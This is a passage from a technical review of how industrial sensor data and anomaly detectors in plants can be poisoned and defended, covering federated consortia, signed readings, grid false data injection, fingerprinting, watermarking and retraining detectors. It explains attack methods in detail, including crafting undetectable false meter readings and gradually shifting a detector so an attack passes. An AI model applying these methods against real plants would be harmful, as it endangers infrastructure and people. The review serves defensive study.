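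That figure depends on a set of nine physical rules. With the team's original five, excluding sites added no significant benefit. Those five missed the ten-hour attack that accounts for most of SWaT's attack readings. After seeing this, the team loosened its settings to find more rules, so the larger set may perform less well against attacks the team has not seen.

As Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge, the proof also has a gap because it shows that a site has some records that obey the rules, but not that the site trained on them. An attacker could submit good records for the check and train on others. For the same reason, the check accepted every site that trained on honest data and then tampered with its update, so the coordinator would still need a robust aggregation rule.

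### How likely is a corrupted member?

In these experiments, between 17% and 50% of the sites are corrupted. Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued that such shares are unrealistic for deployed systems. The earlier studies they reviewed used shares of 20% to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. The team considered 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who corrupt data, and 0.01% for those who take over the training software.

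They found that attacks at those shares did little general damage. On the same image task, corrupting the data of 0.1% of participants lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% with plain averaging, and by less than one percentage point with robust rules. They attribute much of this to the fact that the server in phone-based systems picks a small fraction of the phones for each round, so most rounds include no corrupted phone.

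An industrial consortium does not have this protection, because every member usually takes part in every round. A single corrupted member is also a much larger share of the total, 20% in a consortium of five and 10% in a consortium of ten, so a limit of 0.1% means that no member is corrupted.

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat federations of up to about 100 organisations separately. They consider tampering with updates impractical there because the members have contracts and professionally maintained computers. An attacker would have to break into a large organisation and stay there throughout training, while a member that cheated would risk a breach of contract or prosecution. The researchers did test false data supplied by a small share of the members' own customers, and in a federation with 50 members it had no effect, even with plain averaging.

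This is reasonable evidence that a few bad customers cannot ruin a model shared by 50 banks. It is weaker evidence about five water utilities, because the test used images and shopping records, had ten times as many members, and measured only general loss of accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, though it does not cause general damage. In the engine and water experiments, targeted poisoning succeeded while the overall scores barely changed.

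Researchers have also drawn very different conclusions from the idea that large organisations are trustworthy. *PPFPL* (2025), a proposal for training shared models across organisations, cites members' reputations and assumes that fewer than half are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite similar safeguards but expect almost none to be. Neither figure is based on a count of compromised members in real federations. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers often test defences in isolation and with inconsistent set-ups, so results are hard to compare even when the assumed shares of malicious members match.

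Contracts deter members from cheating and may let the coordinator demand an audit or expel a member, but they do not deter intruders. Nijsse and colleagues cite figures from the security company Dragos, which recorded 119 ransomware groups active against industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 the year before. The groups spent an average of 42 days inside operational networks, long enough to be present for a monthly retraining, although they want ransom payments and have shown no interest in poisoning models.

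For a small consortium, it is more useful to estimate the chance that at least one member has an intruder. If, for illustration, each member had a 2% chance of a serious intrusion in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 10% with five members and about 18% with ten. Adding members reduces each one's influence but increases the chance that at least one is compromised.

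On these assumptions, a consortium should plan for one bad member. Two bad members out of five would be much rarer, at about 0.4% a year. Planning for one favours having at least five members, the smallest number for which Krum's guarantee covers a bad member. If Krum reduces accuracy too much, the median may be the better choice.

The calculation fails if the members share a supplier. If the same contractor installs the training software at all five utilities, one intrusion at the contractor could corrupt all five updates. The corrupted updates would agree, so every rule based on detecting outliers would accept them. The reused certificate that Dahlmanns and colleagues found shows how easily organisations can share a weakness without knowing it.

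## Why measurements are hard to secure inside a running plant

A plant that trains its models alone avoids the risk of corrupted partners, but it still depends on its own sensors. Its engineers could try to secure the readings at the source, for instance by having every device sign the data it sends. Several obstacles make this hard, and some matter much more than others for training data.

### Authentic readings and true readings

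A digital signature shows which device sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. Suppose a tank's level sensor signs a reading of 612 mm. If someone on the network changes the value to 700 mm, the signature no longer matches and the historian can reject the message. But if the real level is 582 mm and dirt on the sensor has added 30 mm, the signature on 612 mm is still valid.

An attacker can also deceive a sensor physically. An ultrasonic level sensor sends a pulse of sound down to the water and times the echo. In *NoiSense*, a study of sensors in water plants, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) describe attacks in which a nearby device supplies a false echo. The sensor would sign the false level like any other reading. They also consider attackers who replace a sensor or swap two of them. They note that in some systems even cutting the wire between a sensor and its controller raises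 no alarm by default.

Many simple sensors cannot sign their readings. They send the PLC an electrical current that rises with the measured level, and this current cannot carry a signature. The PLC is the first device that could sign the reading, and it has to assume the current is correct.

### Old equipment and tight timing

Most OT networks have neither authentication nor encryption, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Age is part of the reason. *Cybersecurity of Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kayan, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) puts the life of OT equipment at over 20 years, compared with three to five for office IT. *Cyber-Physical Security Vulnerabilities Identification and Classification in Smart Manufacturing* (Rahman and Shafae, 2025) adds that a machine's software may be obsolete while its mechanical parts are still considered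 current. It is hard to justify replacing a working press just because its software is out of date.

Updating equipment is difficult too, because plants often run continuously. CISA recommends that engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff all review a change before anyone makes it, and that a full backup be taken before and after. Even scanning an old device for weaknesses may take it offline. Many devices also keep few logs, so an engineer who finds a suspicious month of readings may have little evidence of who caused them.

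Age cannot be the whole explanation. Secure versions of the common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, so they were already on sale when a controller now reaching the end of a 20-year life was new. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the interviews behind CISA's February 2026 paper on the subject. Operators told the agency that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the original component, sometimes with additional licence fees. They also found certificates hard to manage and feared that an expired one could block a critical safety message.

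Another worry was that small processors might not be able to sign messages quickly enough. IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, allows certain protection messages no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end. Kravchik and colleagues likewise list limited computing power and strict timing among the reasons ordinary security tools work poorly in plants.

This objection is much weaker for training data. A historian that logs a tank level once a second has over 300 times as long for each signature as that protection message allows, and the controller doesn't have to wait for the signature. The historian could also store a reading whose certificate has expired and flag it. CISA prefers signing to full encryption partly because unencrypted messages remain readable after a certificate expires.

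Plants can also keep an old controller and add a gateway that signs its messages. Readings would still be unprotected before they reach the gateway, but they would be secured from there to the training set. Cost and upkeep therefore seem to explain better than technical limits why so few plants sign the data they store.

### Redundant sensors with the same weakness

Plants often install several sensors where a wrong reading would be dangerous. Suppose a tank has three level sensors, each faulty 1% of the time, and the controller uses the middle reading. If the faults are independent, two or more will be faulty at once only about 0.03% of the time.

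Kravchik and colleagues argue that redundant sensors protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, because the sensors have the same location and protection and, commonly, the same supply chain. An attacker who can reach one can probably reach the others. The researchers did not survey real plants, but their argument is plausible for identical sensors mounted side by side.

Sensors can also share faults. Ahmed and colleagues point out that ultrasonic readings depend on the speed of sound, which changes with air temperature. On a hot day, three ultrasonic sensors above the same tank could all drift in the same direction unless they correct for temperature, and the middle reading would drift with them.

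Sensors that work in different ways are more useful. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank does not depend on an echo, so neither hot air nor a false echo would affect it. In its 2025 guidance on AI, CISA suggests training staff to check a model's output against other sources, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. But if every cable runs to the same PLC, someone who controls the PLC can still change all the readings at once.

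### When nobody knows the true value

A technician can check a tank level with a dipstick in minutes, but checking the wear on a bearing may mean stopping the machine and opening it. The only sure way to learn how long a bearing will last is to let it fail. The experts who labelled the Petrobras wells sometimes had to enter "unknown", even with the recordings.

Infrequent checks leave a lot of data in doubt. Suppose a technician checks a tank once a month and finds that the sensor reads 15 mm too high. The historian has stored about 2.6 million readings since the last check. The error may have grown by half a millimetre a day or appeared all at once, and the technician cannot tell which from the check. More frequent checks would narrow this down. For a tank, they mostly require more labour, but the problem is much harder to solve for a bearing inside a running turbine.

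### How control can hide a false reading

The readings in an ordinary database don't change the thing they describe. In a plant they do, because a controller acts on them.

Suppose the level sensor begins to read 50 mm too low. The controller is supposed to hold the tank at 600 mm, so it lets in water until the sensor reports 600 mm, when the real level is 650 mm. If the target is *s* and the sensor reads *b* too low, then once the tank settles:

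recorded level = s

real level = s + b

After the fault, the controller changes the actual level in the tank until the sensor reading returns to normal, so the archived level data look the same as before even though the tank level is now wrong.

An attacker can use the same effect to do damage. In an example from Kravchik and colleagues, false readings make a full tank look nearly empty, so the controller would keep filling it until it overflows. The commands to the pump are real and the historian records them correctly, so an unrecognised attack is stored as normal operating data.

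Finding the faulty sensor does not fully repair the archive. An engineer who knows when the error began can correct the recorded levels by adding 50 mm. The pressures and pump times from those weeks are accurate, but they describe a tank that was 50 mm too full, so the engineer still has to decide whether to label the data from that period as normal.

The same side effects can also expose the fault. When the real level rises by 50 mm, the pressure at the bottom of the tank rises too, and a model that compares the level and pressure readings could detect the mismatch. This works only if the pressure readings are correct and the model did not learn the relationship from data recorded during the fault.

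### Network barriers and physical laws

Plants that cannot easily secure each device can limit who reaches it. CISA calls dividing the network into segments one of the most effective controls in operational technology (OT). Plants do this with firewalls, with closely guarded computers that all remote users must go through, and with data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. In its 2025 guidance, CISA recommends pushing data out of the plant to AI systems without giving them lasting access to the plant's network.

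A data diode could stop an intruder in a cloud database from reaching the tank's sensor, but not from editing the cloud copy of the data. Nor would it block false readings. CISA also warns that segmentation alone is not foolproof, because staff can misconfigure it or carry an infected memory stick from one segment to another. Still, if no outsider can write to the historian, engineers can check the exported copy against the original data stored there.

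Physical laws also limit an attacker. If 30 litres a minute flow into a tank with a floor area of 1.5 square metres and nothing flows out, the level rises by 20 mm a minute. A reading that jumps by 100 mm in a minute must be wrong, even if it is signed. Engineers can apply similar balance checks to a training set before using it.

Ochoa (2019), in *Sensor and Process Fingerprinting in ICS*, names two weaknesses in this approach: it is hard to list every physical rule a plant should obey, and small deviations accumulate. If the flow meter in the example is accurate only to within 5%, the check has to tolerate an error of 1 mm a minute. A false reading that drifts at that rate will be 60 mm out after an hour.

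### False measurements that fit the model

An attacker who can change the readings of several meters may be able to satisfy a consistency check exactly, without relying on its tolerance. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed this for the software that grid operators use to estimate the condition of their network.

Operators do not measure everything they need to know. They combine many meter readings with a model of the grid and calculate the most likely values of the unknown quantities, which engineers call the state. If *z* is the list of readings, *x* the state, *H* the model that links them and *e* the ordinary measurement error, then:

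z = Hx + e

The software finds an estimate x̂ and checks how well it explains the readings. It reports bad data if the mismatch exceeds a threshold τ:

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Now suppose somebody adds false amounts to the readings, chosen so that they equal *Hc* for some *c*. These are the changes the meters would have shown if the state had really moved by *c*. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the mismatch becomes:

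(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same mismatch as before, so readings that would have passed the check still pass it, however large *c* is.

In a simplified example, a substation supplies two districts. One meter measures the total power, and each district has its own meter. With no losses, the total should equal the sum of the two district readings.

| Readings (megawatts) | Total | District A | District B | Passes the check? |
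|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 100 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| One meter changed | 100 | 50 | 60 | No, out by 10 |
| A and the total changed | 110 | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| A and B changed | 100 | 50 | 50 | Yes |

Liu, Ning and Reiter assume an attacker who knows how the grid is configured, which determines *H*. The attacker must also be able to alter every meter whose reading has to change to keep the false data consistent, which means two of the three meters in this example. Someone who controls only the meter for District A will be caught.

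Protecting selected meters therefore helps. If the operator protects only the meter for the total, an attacker can still alter the district readings to shift 10 megawatts from one district to the other. If the operator also protects the meter for District A, no false set of readings passes the check, because the two protected values determine the third. The example has two unknowns, the power to each district, and needs two protected meters.

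The same holds for larger grids. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) credits earlier researchers with proving that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to rule out undetectable attacks. The set needs as many meters as there are unknowns, which could be several hundred in a large grid. An operator who can't afford to protect them all could protect only the meters that determine the most important quantities. In the example, protecting one meter is enough to secure the figure for District A.

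The original result is well known, but it rests on a simplified model of the grid. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014), a review, points out that the attack and several early defences rely on the DC model, which uses only linear equations. Power flows in a real grid are not linear, so false readings that fit the DC model exactly may fit a fuller model less well. The review also cites later work on attacks against the fuller model.

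Liu, Ning and Reiter studied live monitoring and did not train a model on the false readings. But if a utility archived those readings, a balance check based on the same equations would also accept them as training data. The check can still catch faults and careless attacks, because their errors would agree with each other only by chance.

### Recognising a sensor by its noise

Even when the water in a tank is still, a level sensor's readings jitter slightly. Tiny manufacturing differences give each sensor its own pattern of noise, and Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the pattern could identify the sensor.

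They used 44 sensors: 21 industrial ones in two water testbeds, including SWaT, and 23 cheap ultrasonic ones. They recorded a reading every second and settled on cutting the recordings into 120-second pieces. For each piece they calculated eight statistics, such as the spread of the noise and the frequencies it contained. They then trained a classifier to tell which sensor had produced each piece.

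The classifier's accuracy ranged from 90% for SWaT's three ultrasonic level sensors to 99% for two radar sensors. Guessing between two sensors would have scored 50%, so the 96.4% it achieved on 20 cheap sensors is more impressive, though it recognised the hardest of those only 86% of the time. The team also moved SWaT's level sensors between tanks over six months, and the fingerprints remained usable.

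This method is inexpensive to run because it needs no new hardware, although somebody has to add code to a controller or another computer. It also doesn't affect the process. False warnings are likely to be a bigger problem than the expense. At 90% accuracy, a plant that tested a level sensor every two minutes would get a wrong result about once every 20 minutes. The plant could require several suspicious results in a row before issuing a warning, but real warnings would then come later.

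The level sensors also had to be tested while the water was still, because sloshing adds its own noise. A follow-up paper, *Noise matters* (Ahmed, Zhou and Mathur, 2018), used a model of the process to build fingerprints during normal operation, and identified a range of SWaT sensors with up to 98% accuracy.

An attacker who replays a sensor's old readings replays its noise as well. The NoiSense team acknowledged that their basic method might miss such an attack, and proposed adding a challenge that the sensor has to respond to.

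### Testing whether the readings are live

Physical watermarking is a challenge of this kind. The plant makes a small random change to a command, such as how far a valve should open, and checks whether the sensors show the expected effect. Replayed sensor readings will not match the current random changes.

*A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) tested this on WADI, a water distribution testbed next to SWaT. In the scenario, a thief diverts water while replaying normal readings to hide the loss. In an earlier experiment, the testbed's detector missed the theft when the thief replayed every sensor and actuator signal the detector used.

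The team randomly varied the valves feeding six consumer tanks between 25% and 45% open. Smaller openings changed the flow too little to notice, and larger ones brought it close to its maximum. A statistical test then compared batches of readings with a plant model's predictions.

With 250 readings in each batch, the test detected every replay on five of the tanks but only 70.6% on the sixth. Doubling the batch size raised the sixth tank's rate to 81.3%. With ten readings, the rates ranged from 53% to 88%. At one reading a second, a batch of 250 would take about four minutes to collect. The team chose 250 partly because it kept false alarms low, but did not give a false-alarm rate for each tank.

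Watermarking, unlike noise fingerprinting, interferes with the process. The team had to override the controllers that normally adjust the valves, so the tanks received the right flow only on average. Moving a valve more often uses more energy and causes more wear, but moving it less often gives an attacker longer to learn the pattern. Wear may be a minor problem with modern equipment. The team cites industrial valves rated for over 200 million cycles, which would last about 380 years at one movement a minute.

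The loss of control quality is probably harder to accept. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024), which proposes a watermark based on time delays, names two measures for judging any watermark, this loss and the rate at which the watermark exposes replays.

Random valve positions don't work for equipment that can only be on or off, like many pumps. *Time Constant* (2024) instead proposes a random delay before switching. For one tank, it gives a range of delays, about 417 to 745 seconds, that would not bring the system into a critical state. Many other processes cannot tolerate a delay that long.

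The WADI experiment did not include an attacker who records watermarked readings and learns from them. *DynaMark* (2025), a proposal for machine-tool controllers, addresses the broader problem of fixed watermarks by adjusting the random signal to the machine's state and the detector's performance.

The table compares these methods with signatures on the tank's level sensor, assuming that the sensor is able to sign its readings.

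| What goes wrong | Signature | Noise fingerprint | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a reading on the network | Detects it | Usually detects it | Detects it if the false value ignores the valve |
| Someone replays old readings | Detects it if the message includes a signed time | Misses it | Usually detects it |
| Someone replaces the sensor | Detects it unless the new sensor has the old key | Usually detects it | Misses it if the new sensor follows the water level |
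| Someone supplies a false echo | Misses it | Detected it in tests | Detects it if the echo ignores the valve |
| Dirt adds 30 mm | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it |

The dirty sensor passes the checks because it is the right sensor, its readings are live, and they rise and fall with the water. Only a comparison with another measurement, such as one from a pressure sensor or a dipstick, would reveal the missing 30 mm.

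## Retraining on live plant data

An anomaly detector that retrains on readings from a dirty sensor may come to treat the sensor's error as normal. Engineers could avoid this by training the detector only once, but it would become outdated as the plant changed.

An outdated detector causes trouble mostly through false alarms. *METANOIA* (2025), a proposal for detecting intrusions in computer systems, warns that concept drift can raise false alarms to an unacceptable level. It argues that neither collecting unlimited training data nor strictly constraining what users do is feasible. Plants have the same difficulty, since operators can't stop pumps from wearing.

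A sensible precaution is to retrain only on readings that raised no alarm. Real drift is usually gradual, so it passes this filter, while sudden false values are excluded. However, an attacker can also get past the filter by changing values gradually.

### Moving a detector 6 mm at a time

Suppose a detector has learned that the level in a tank averages 500 mm, and it accepts any reading within 30 mm of that mean. Once a week it retrains on the readings it accepted, giving them a weight of 0.2:

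new mean = 0.8 × old mean + 0.2 × average of the week's accepted readings

An attacker who controls the level sensor wants the detector to accept a reading of 620 mm. Sending 620 mm immediately would set off the alarm, and the filter would keep the reading out of the training data. But if the attacker makes the sensor report 530 mm all week, the detector accepts every reading, and retraining raises its mean to 506 mm. The following week it accepts readings up to 536 mm. As long as the attacker keeps the readings at the upper edge of the band, each retraining raises the mean by 0.2 × 30 = 6 mm. After 15 retrainings the mean is 590 mm and the detector accepts 620 mm, without having raised an alarm.

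| Setting | Movement per retraining | Retrainings until it accepts 620 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm band, weight 0.2 | 6 mm | 15 |
| 30 mm band, weight 0.1 | 3 mm | 30 |
| 15 mm band, weight 0.2 | 3 mm | 35 |
| 30 mm band, weight 0.2, mean never more than 20 mm from its original value | 6 mm, then none | Never |

Halving the band more than doubles the time, because the mean moves half as fast and has to travel further, to 605 mm instead of 590 mm. With the 20 mm cap, the mean stops at 520 mm and the detector never accepts anything above 550 mm, however long the attack lasts.

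### What the safeguards cost when the process really changes

Suppose nobody is attacking the plant and the tank really settles 5 mm higher each week, perhaps because of a worn valve. The detector's mean lags behind the true level. With the 30 mm band, the gap levels off near 25 mm, so the detector keeps accepting readings. With the 15 mm band, the gap passes 15 mm in the fifth week and the detector rejects every reading. Because it learns only from readings it accepts, it stops learning, and the alarms continue until an engineer steps in.

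The fastest steady change this detector can follow is the weight multiplied by the band, which is 6 mm per retraining with the wider band and 3 mm with the narrower one. An attacker can move the detector at the same maximum rate, so an engineer who narrows the band or lowers the weight to slow an attacker also slows the detector's response to real change by the same amount.

Sudden changes are even harder to handle. If operators raise the target level from 500 to 540 mm, even the 30 mm band excludes all the new readings, and someone has to reset the detector by hand. A rise to 520 mm would fit within the 30 mm band but not the 15 mm one.

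Under the cap, the detector adjusts at full speed to small changes but stops adjusting once the mean reaches 520 mm. If the tank keeps rising by 5 mm a week, the alarms start in the eleventh week, when the level passes 550 mm. An engineer then has to decide whether to approve a new starting point. The engineer needs evidence from outside the retraining loop, such as a dipstick measurement or a fixed set of reference data, because real drift and a slow attack look the same in the sensor's history.

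The filter can even prevent a detector from recovering after an attack. If the attacker in the example stops after five retrainings, the mean is 530 mm and the detector still accepts true readings of 500 mm, so the mean drifts back down. If the attacker stops after six, the mean is 536 mm and the detector rejects the true readings, so the mean stays at 536 mm.

### Attackers who control only some of the readings

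The attacker in the example supplies every reading. Kloft and Laskov also worked out what happens when an attacker supplies only a share ν of the new data. For a detector that accepts readings within a distance *r* of its mean, the expected shift can never exceed:

r × ν / (1 − ν)

Someone who could alter the tank's readings on two days out of every 30 would control about 7% of them and could move the mean by only about 2 mm. To move it by the 90 mm needed in the example, they would have to control 75% of the readings.

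The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the honest readings. In the tank, it would start rejecting them once its mean passed 530 mm. This would give the attacker a larger share of the training data, but it would also cause many false alarms. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose a further safeguard, in which the detector reverts to a saved safe version and stops learning for a while if false alarms exceed a set rate. If an attacker controls 10% of the readings and the false-alarm limit is 1%, the mean could shift by at most about 3.7 mm.

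A real change in the plant's process also produces a burst of false alarms, so this safeguard would return the detector to an older version just when it needs to learn something new.

When the attacker supplies all the new data, there is no such limit. Kloft and Laskov tested this on real web traffic, with 250 requests in the training set and 20 kinds of attack. To get an attack accepted, they never needed to add false requests equal to more than 35% of the training set, and sometimes they needed none.

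### 2020: ten attacks that stayed visible

A single mean for a tank level is much simpler than the neural networks that researchers propose for plants. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) describe *Can't Boil This Frog* as the first study of poisoning against an autoencoder that retrains on live data. Their attacker controls a sensor but not the network behind the controller, and the detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm.

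They took ten attacks from the SWaT recording and tried to get the detector to accept each one by feeding it false readings beforehand. They had to leave out five other attacks because the sensors involved behaved differently in the normal and attack recordings, so the detector could not model them well. The dataset covers only 11 days, but it contains enough drift to cause this problem.

Poisoning could not hide any of the ten attacks at full size. Many of them set a sensor to a value far outside its normal range. In one, the false tank level was 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. The team then reduced the size of the attacks, and four succeeded. One of the four was too small to trigger the alarm even without poisoning, but lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 exposed it. Poisoning hid the other three, and adding two related variables to the model exposed them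 again.

Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated". They suggested that the laws of physics help, because a false water level has to agree with the flows and pump states around it. In their tests on artificial signals, the amount of false data needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. This is some evidence that dilution can protect a detector that retrains, although even the larger training sets were small.

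### 2021: most attacks could be hidden

A year later, Kravchik and colleagues got a much less reassuring result with the same kind of detector. Their 2021 paper covers seven SWaT attacks that all falsify a tank level. It also varies the sequence length, which is the number of consecutive readings the detector examines together.

The table shows how many poisoning samples it took to hide each attack. Each sample is a stretch of false data covering at least one full cycle of the signal. The team tried two methods of generating the samples, and the table gives the smaller of the two counts.

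| SWaT attack | Alarm threshold | 2 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings | 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 1 | Not hidden | Not hidden | Not hidden |
| 31 | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 33 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 36 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

With a sequence length of two, the attacker could hide all seven attacks, six of them with a single sample. Longer sequences usually required several times as much false data, but only attack 16, which gradually lowers the reported level, became impossible to hide within the 300 attempts the team allowed. At the looser threshold of 0.2, one or two samples hid attack 16 at every sequence length.

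The team still saw some natural resistance in these detectors. Most of their attacks required a long run of false data, often more than the original training set contained. During that time, the plant might drift and undo the effect, or an operator might notice.

### Why the two studies disagree

Sequence length does not explain the difference, because the 2020 detector processed two readings at a time, the setting that the 2021 paper found easiest to poison.

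The size of the attacks explains some of the difference between the two studies. The 2020 study used the values that SWaT had recorded, some of which were far from normal. The 2021 paper dropped the three of those ten attacks that did not involve tank levels. None of the seven attacks in the 2021 paper changed a reading by more than the width of its normal range.

The use of simulated attacks probably matters more. The 2021 team had no access to the testbed, and the SWaT recording contains only the false readings, so they did not know the true level during each attack. They tried to reconstruct it but judged the results too imprecise, so they took stretches of normal data and changed the level readings as the original attacker had.

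A simulated attack changes only the level and leaves the other variables as they were on an ordinary day. In a recorded attack, the pumps and valves have already responded to the false level, so several variables look odd at once and the poisoning has to account for all of them. Both studies modelled attacks 33 and 36 with the same four variables. In the 2020 study, neither attack could be hidden, even at reduced size, but in the 2021 study one sample was enough to hide them.

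The studies also differed in other ways, including how the team scaled the data and mixed old and new records during retraining, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The 2021 results probably make poisoning look easier than it would be in a real plant. The 2020 results may make it look harder, since an attacker planning months ahead could choose a subtler false reading than the ones in SWaT.

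### How much the attacker has to know

Both studies assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters and when it retrains. The 2021 paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems. The assumption is reasonable for finding a worst case, but few attackers would know that much about a particular plant.

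Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, relaxed the assumption in tests on artificial signals. In one set of tests, the attacker was wrong about the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training. The paper reports that 40% of successful attacks still worked with one alternative optimiser and 28% with another. Those percentages seem too low, because the detailed results list 16 successful attacks, of which 13 (81%) still worked with the first alternative and 9 (56%) with the second.

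Guessing the wrong type of neural network was a much bigger obstacle for the attacker. The team prepared false data for an autoencoder and used it on a detector that was a convolutional network instead. The poisoning failed in all 70 combinations of settings. It still reduced the convolutional network's error on the attack being hidden by about as much as the autoencoder's, so that attack became less conspicuous but was still visible.

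Keeping a detector's design private helps a plant somewhat, but it would be unwise to depend on that secrecy. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. They add that anyone who can observe an anomaly detector's input data can train a good approximation of the detector.

### 2022: a chemical plant that reacts

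The tank example and the SWaT studies leave out the plant's response. A controller holding the tank at 500 mm would respond to a constant false reading of 530 mm by letting water out. The tank could run dry in the first week, long before the detector learned to accept 620 mm. An attacker therefore has to poison the detector without upsetting the process too soon.

The 2022 study tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant that turns four gases into two liquid products. The plant has 41 measurements and, in this version, 20 controllers that keep it stable. If a pressure, temperature or liquid level passes a safety limit, the plant shuts down.

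The simulated attacker controlled one sensor and wanted to force a shutdown. This was difficult even without a detector, because the controllers corrected small and medium disturbances. Large ones shut the plant down at once, which revealed the attack. The team found four scenarios that worked. In one, a sensor overstated the flow of liquid out of a vessel. The controller closed a valve to compensate, and liquid built up behind it. When the false readings stopped, the valve opened again and the liquid overfilled the next vessel.

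Poisoning the detector beforehand suppressed most of its alerts. In three scenarios the number of alerts fell from 276, 73 and 133 to zero. In the fourth it fell from 349 to 71, and those alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to act on. The poisoning took between 4 and 11 samples, although the detector examined 20 readings at a time. The safety limits worked independently of the detector, so the plant still shut down instead of continuing in a dangerous state.

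These results show that poisoning is still possible when a plant reacts to false readings, but the reactions complicate it considerably. The same false readings could cause a shutdown at one moment and have no serious effect slightly later. The poisoning also disturbed the process. In one scenario, the plant shut down more often after poisoning, and in response to smaller false readings, so an attacker risked stopping the plant too early. One of the team's two methods was too unpredictable to use on the live simulation.

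To get the timing right, the team trained separate models to predict how the plant would respond and when it would shut down, using between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases for each scenario. An attacker could not practise like this on a working plant and would need an accurate simulation of it. The team's simulation had no operators, who might have investigated the repeated disturbances.

### Thresholds, longer sequences and paired detectors

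Lowering the alarm threshold has the same effect as narrowing the band in the tank example. In the 2021 tests on attack 7, the attacker needed more false data as the threshold fell, and below a certain point could not hide the attack. The usual threshold of 0.2 allowed an error equal to a fifth of a variable's normal range. The team found they could lower it to 0.05 without causing any false alarms on SWaT.

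A plant should not copy the figure of 0.05. The absence of false alarms in one short recording is weak evidence that there will be none next year, when the process will have drifted. The threshold that protects best against poisoning is also the first that drift will make unusable.

Lengthening the sequences from one reading to 40 lowered the detector's average F1-score on SWaT only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.824. Longer sequences probably protect against poisoning because they overlap, so a false reading has to fit its neighbours in every sequence that contains it. The Tennessee Eastman results show that even a sequence of 20 does not guarantee protection.

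The team also ran two detectors side by side, one examining two readings at a time and the other 22, and counted an alarm from either. Hiding a fairly large attack took eight samples against the short-sequence detector alone, five against the long-sequence one alone, and 62 against both together. This is the most promising of the three measures, but the team tested it only on artificial signals, and two detectors would presumably produce more false alarms than one.

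The network's last layer already provides a less obvious safeguard, because it can only produce values between −1 and 1. Like the cap on the tank's mean, this sets a limit that retraining cannot move, so the detector can never predict a value outside that range. The limit is loose, since normal data runs only from −0.5 to 0.5, but it needs no extra computation.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Kravchik and Shabtai worked on all three studies, and no independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. Ozbek and colleagues, whose 2026 tests used fixed archives, still cite the 2021 and 2022 papers as the work on detectors that retrain. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of systems that choose and update their own models for networks of connected devices, describes the security of such systems against poisoning as "sparsely studied".

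Some newer systems keep a store of old examples and mix them into every retraining so that the model does not forget what it learned earlier. In the tank, this would pull the mean back towards 500 mm. But *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that the store is itself a target. A false example in the store is reused at every later update, so the damage builds up. The paper concerns network traffic, but a plant that kept a store of "known good" sensor readings would have to protect it for the same reason.

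Another approach is regularisation, which here penalises a model for moving too far from what it has already learned. It resembles the 20 mm cap, but the resistance increases gradually. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses how far regularisation can protect a model, and distinguishes attackers who poison a fixed number of updates from those who keep going indefinitely. In a plant, an intruder whom the security team removes after a month belongs to the first group, and one who controls a compromised sensor that nobody suspects belongs to the second.

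The strongest guarantee comes from *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025), which calculates an upper limit on the damage any attacker can do, even one who watches the model after every update and adapts. One of the models it analyses is a running mean that updates in the same way as the tank detector, with random noise added as a defence. The method then chooses settings that balance accuracy on clean data against the worst-case damage.

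They tested it on simple image classifiers with between 1% and 5% of the training data corrupted. The damage from three types of attack always stayed below the calculated ceiling. The method covers only running means and linear classifiers, so it cannot yet certify an autoencoder. The team did not test it on plant data.

The guarantee for the running mean also depends on Bose and colleagues' assumption that false data must stay within a fixed distance of the true mean. This assumption fails in the tank because the accepted range moves with the detector, which lets the attacker reach 620 mm. If the filter always compared new readings with the original range of 470 to 530 mm, the mean could never pass 530 mm. However, someone at the plant would then have to approve a new range whenever the process really moved outside the old one.

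## Provenance: records of where training data came from

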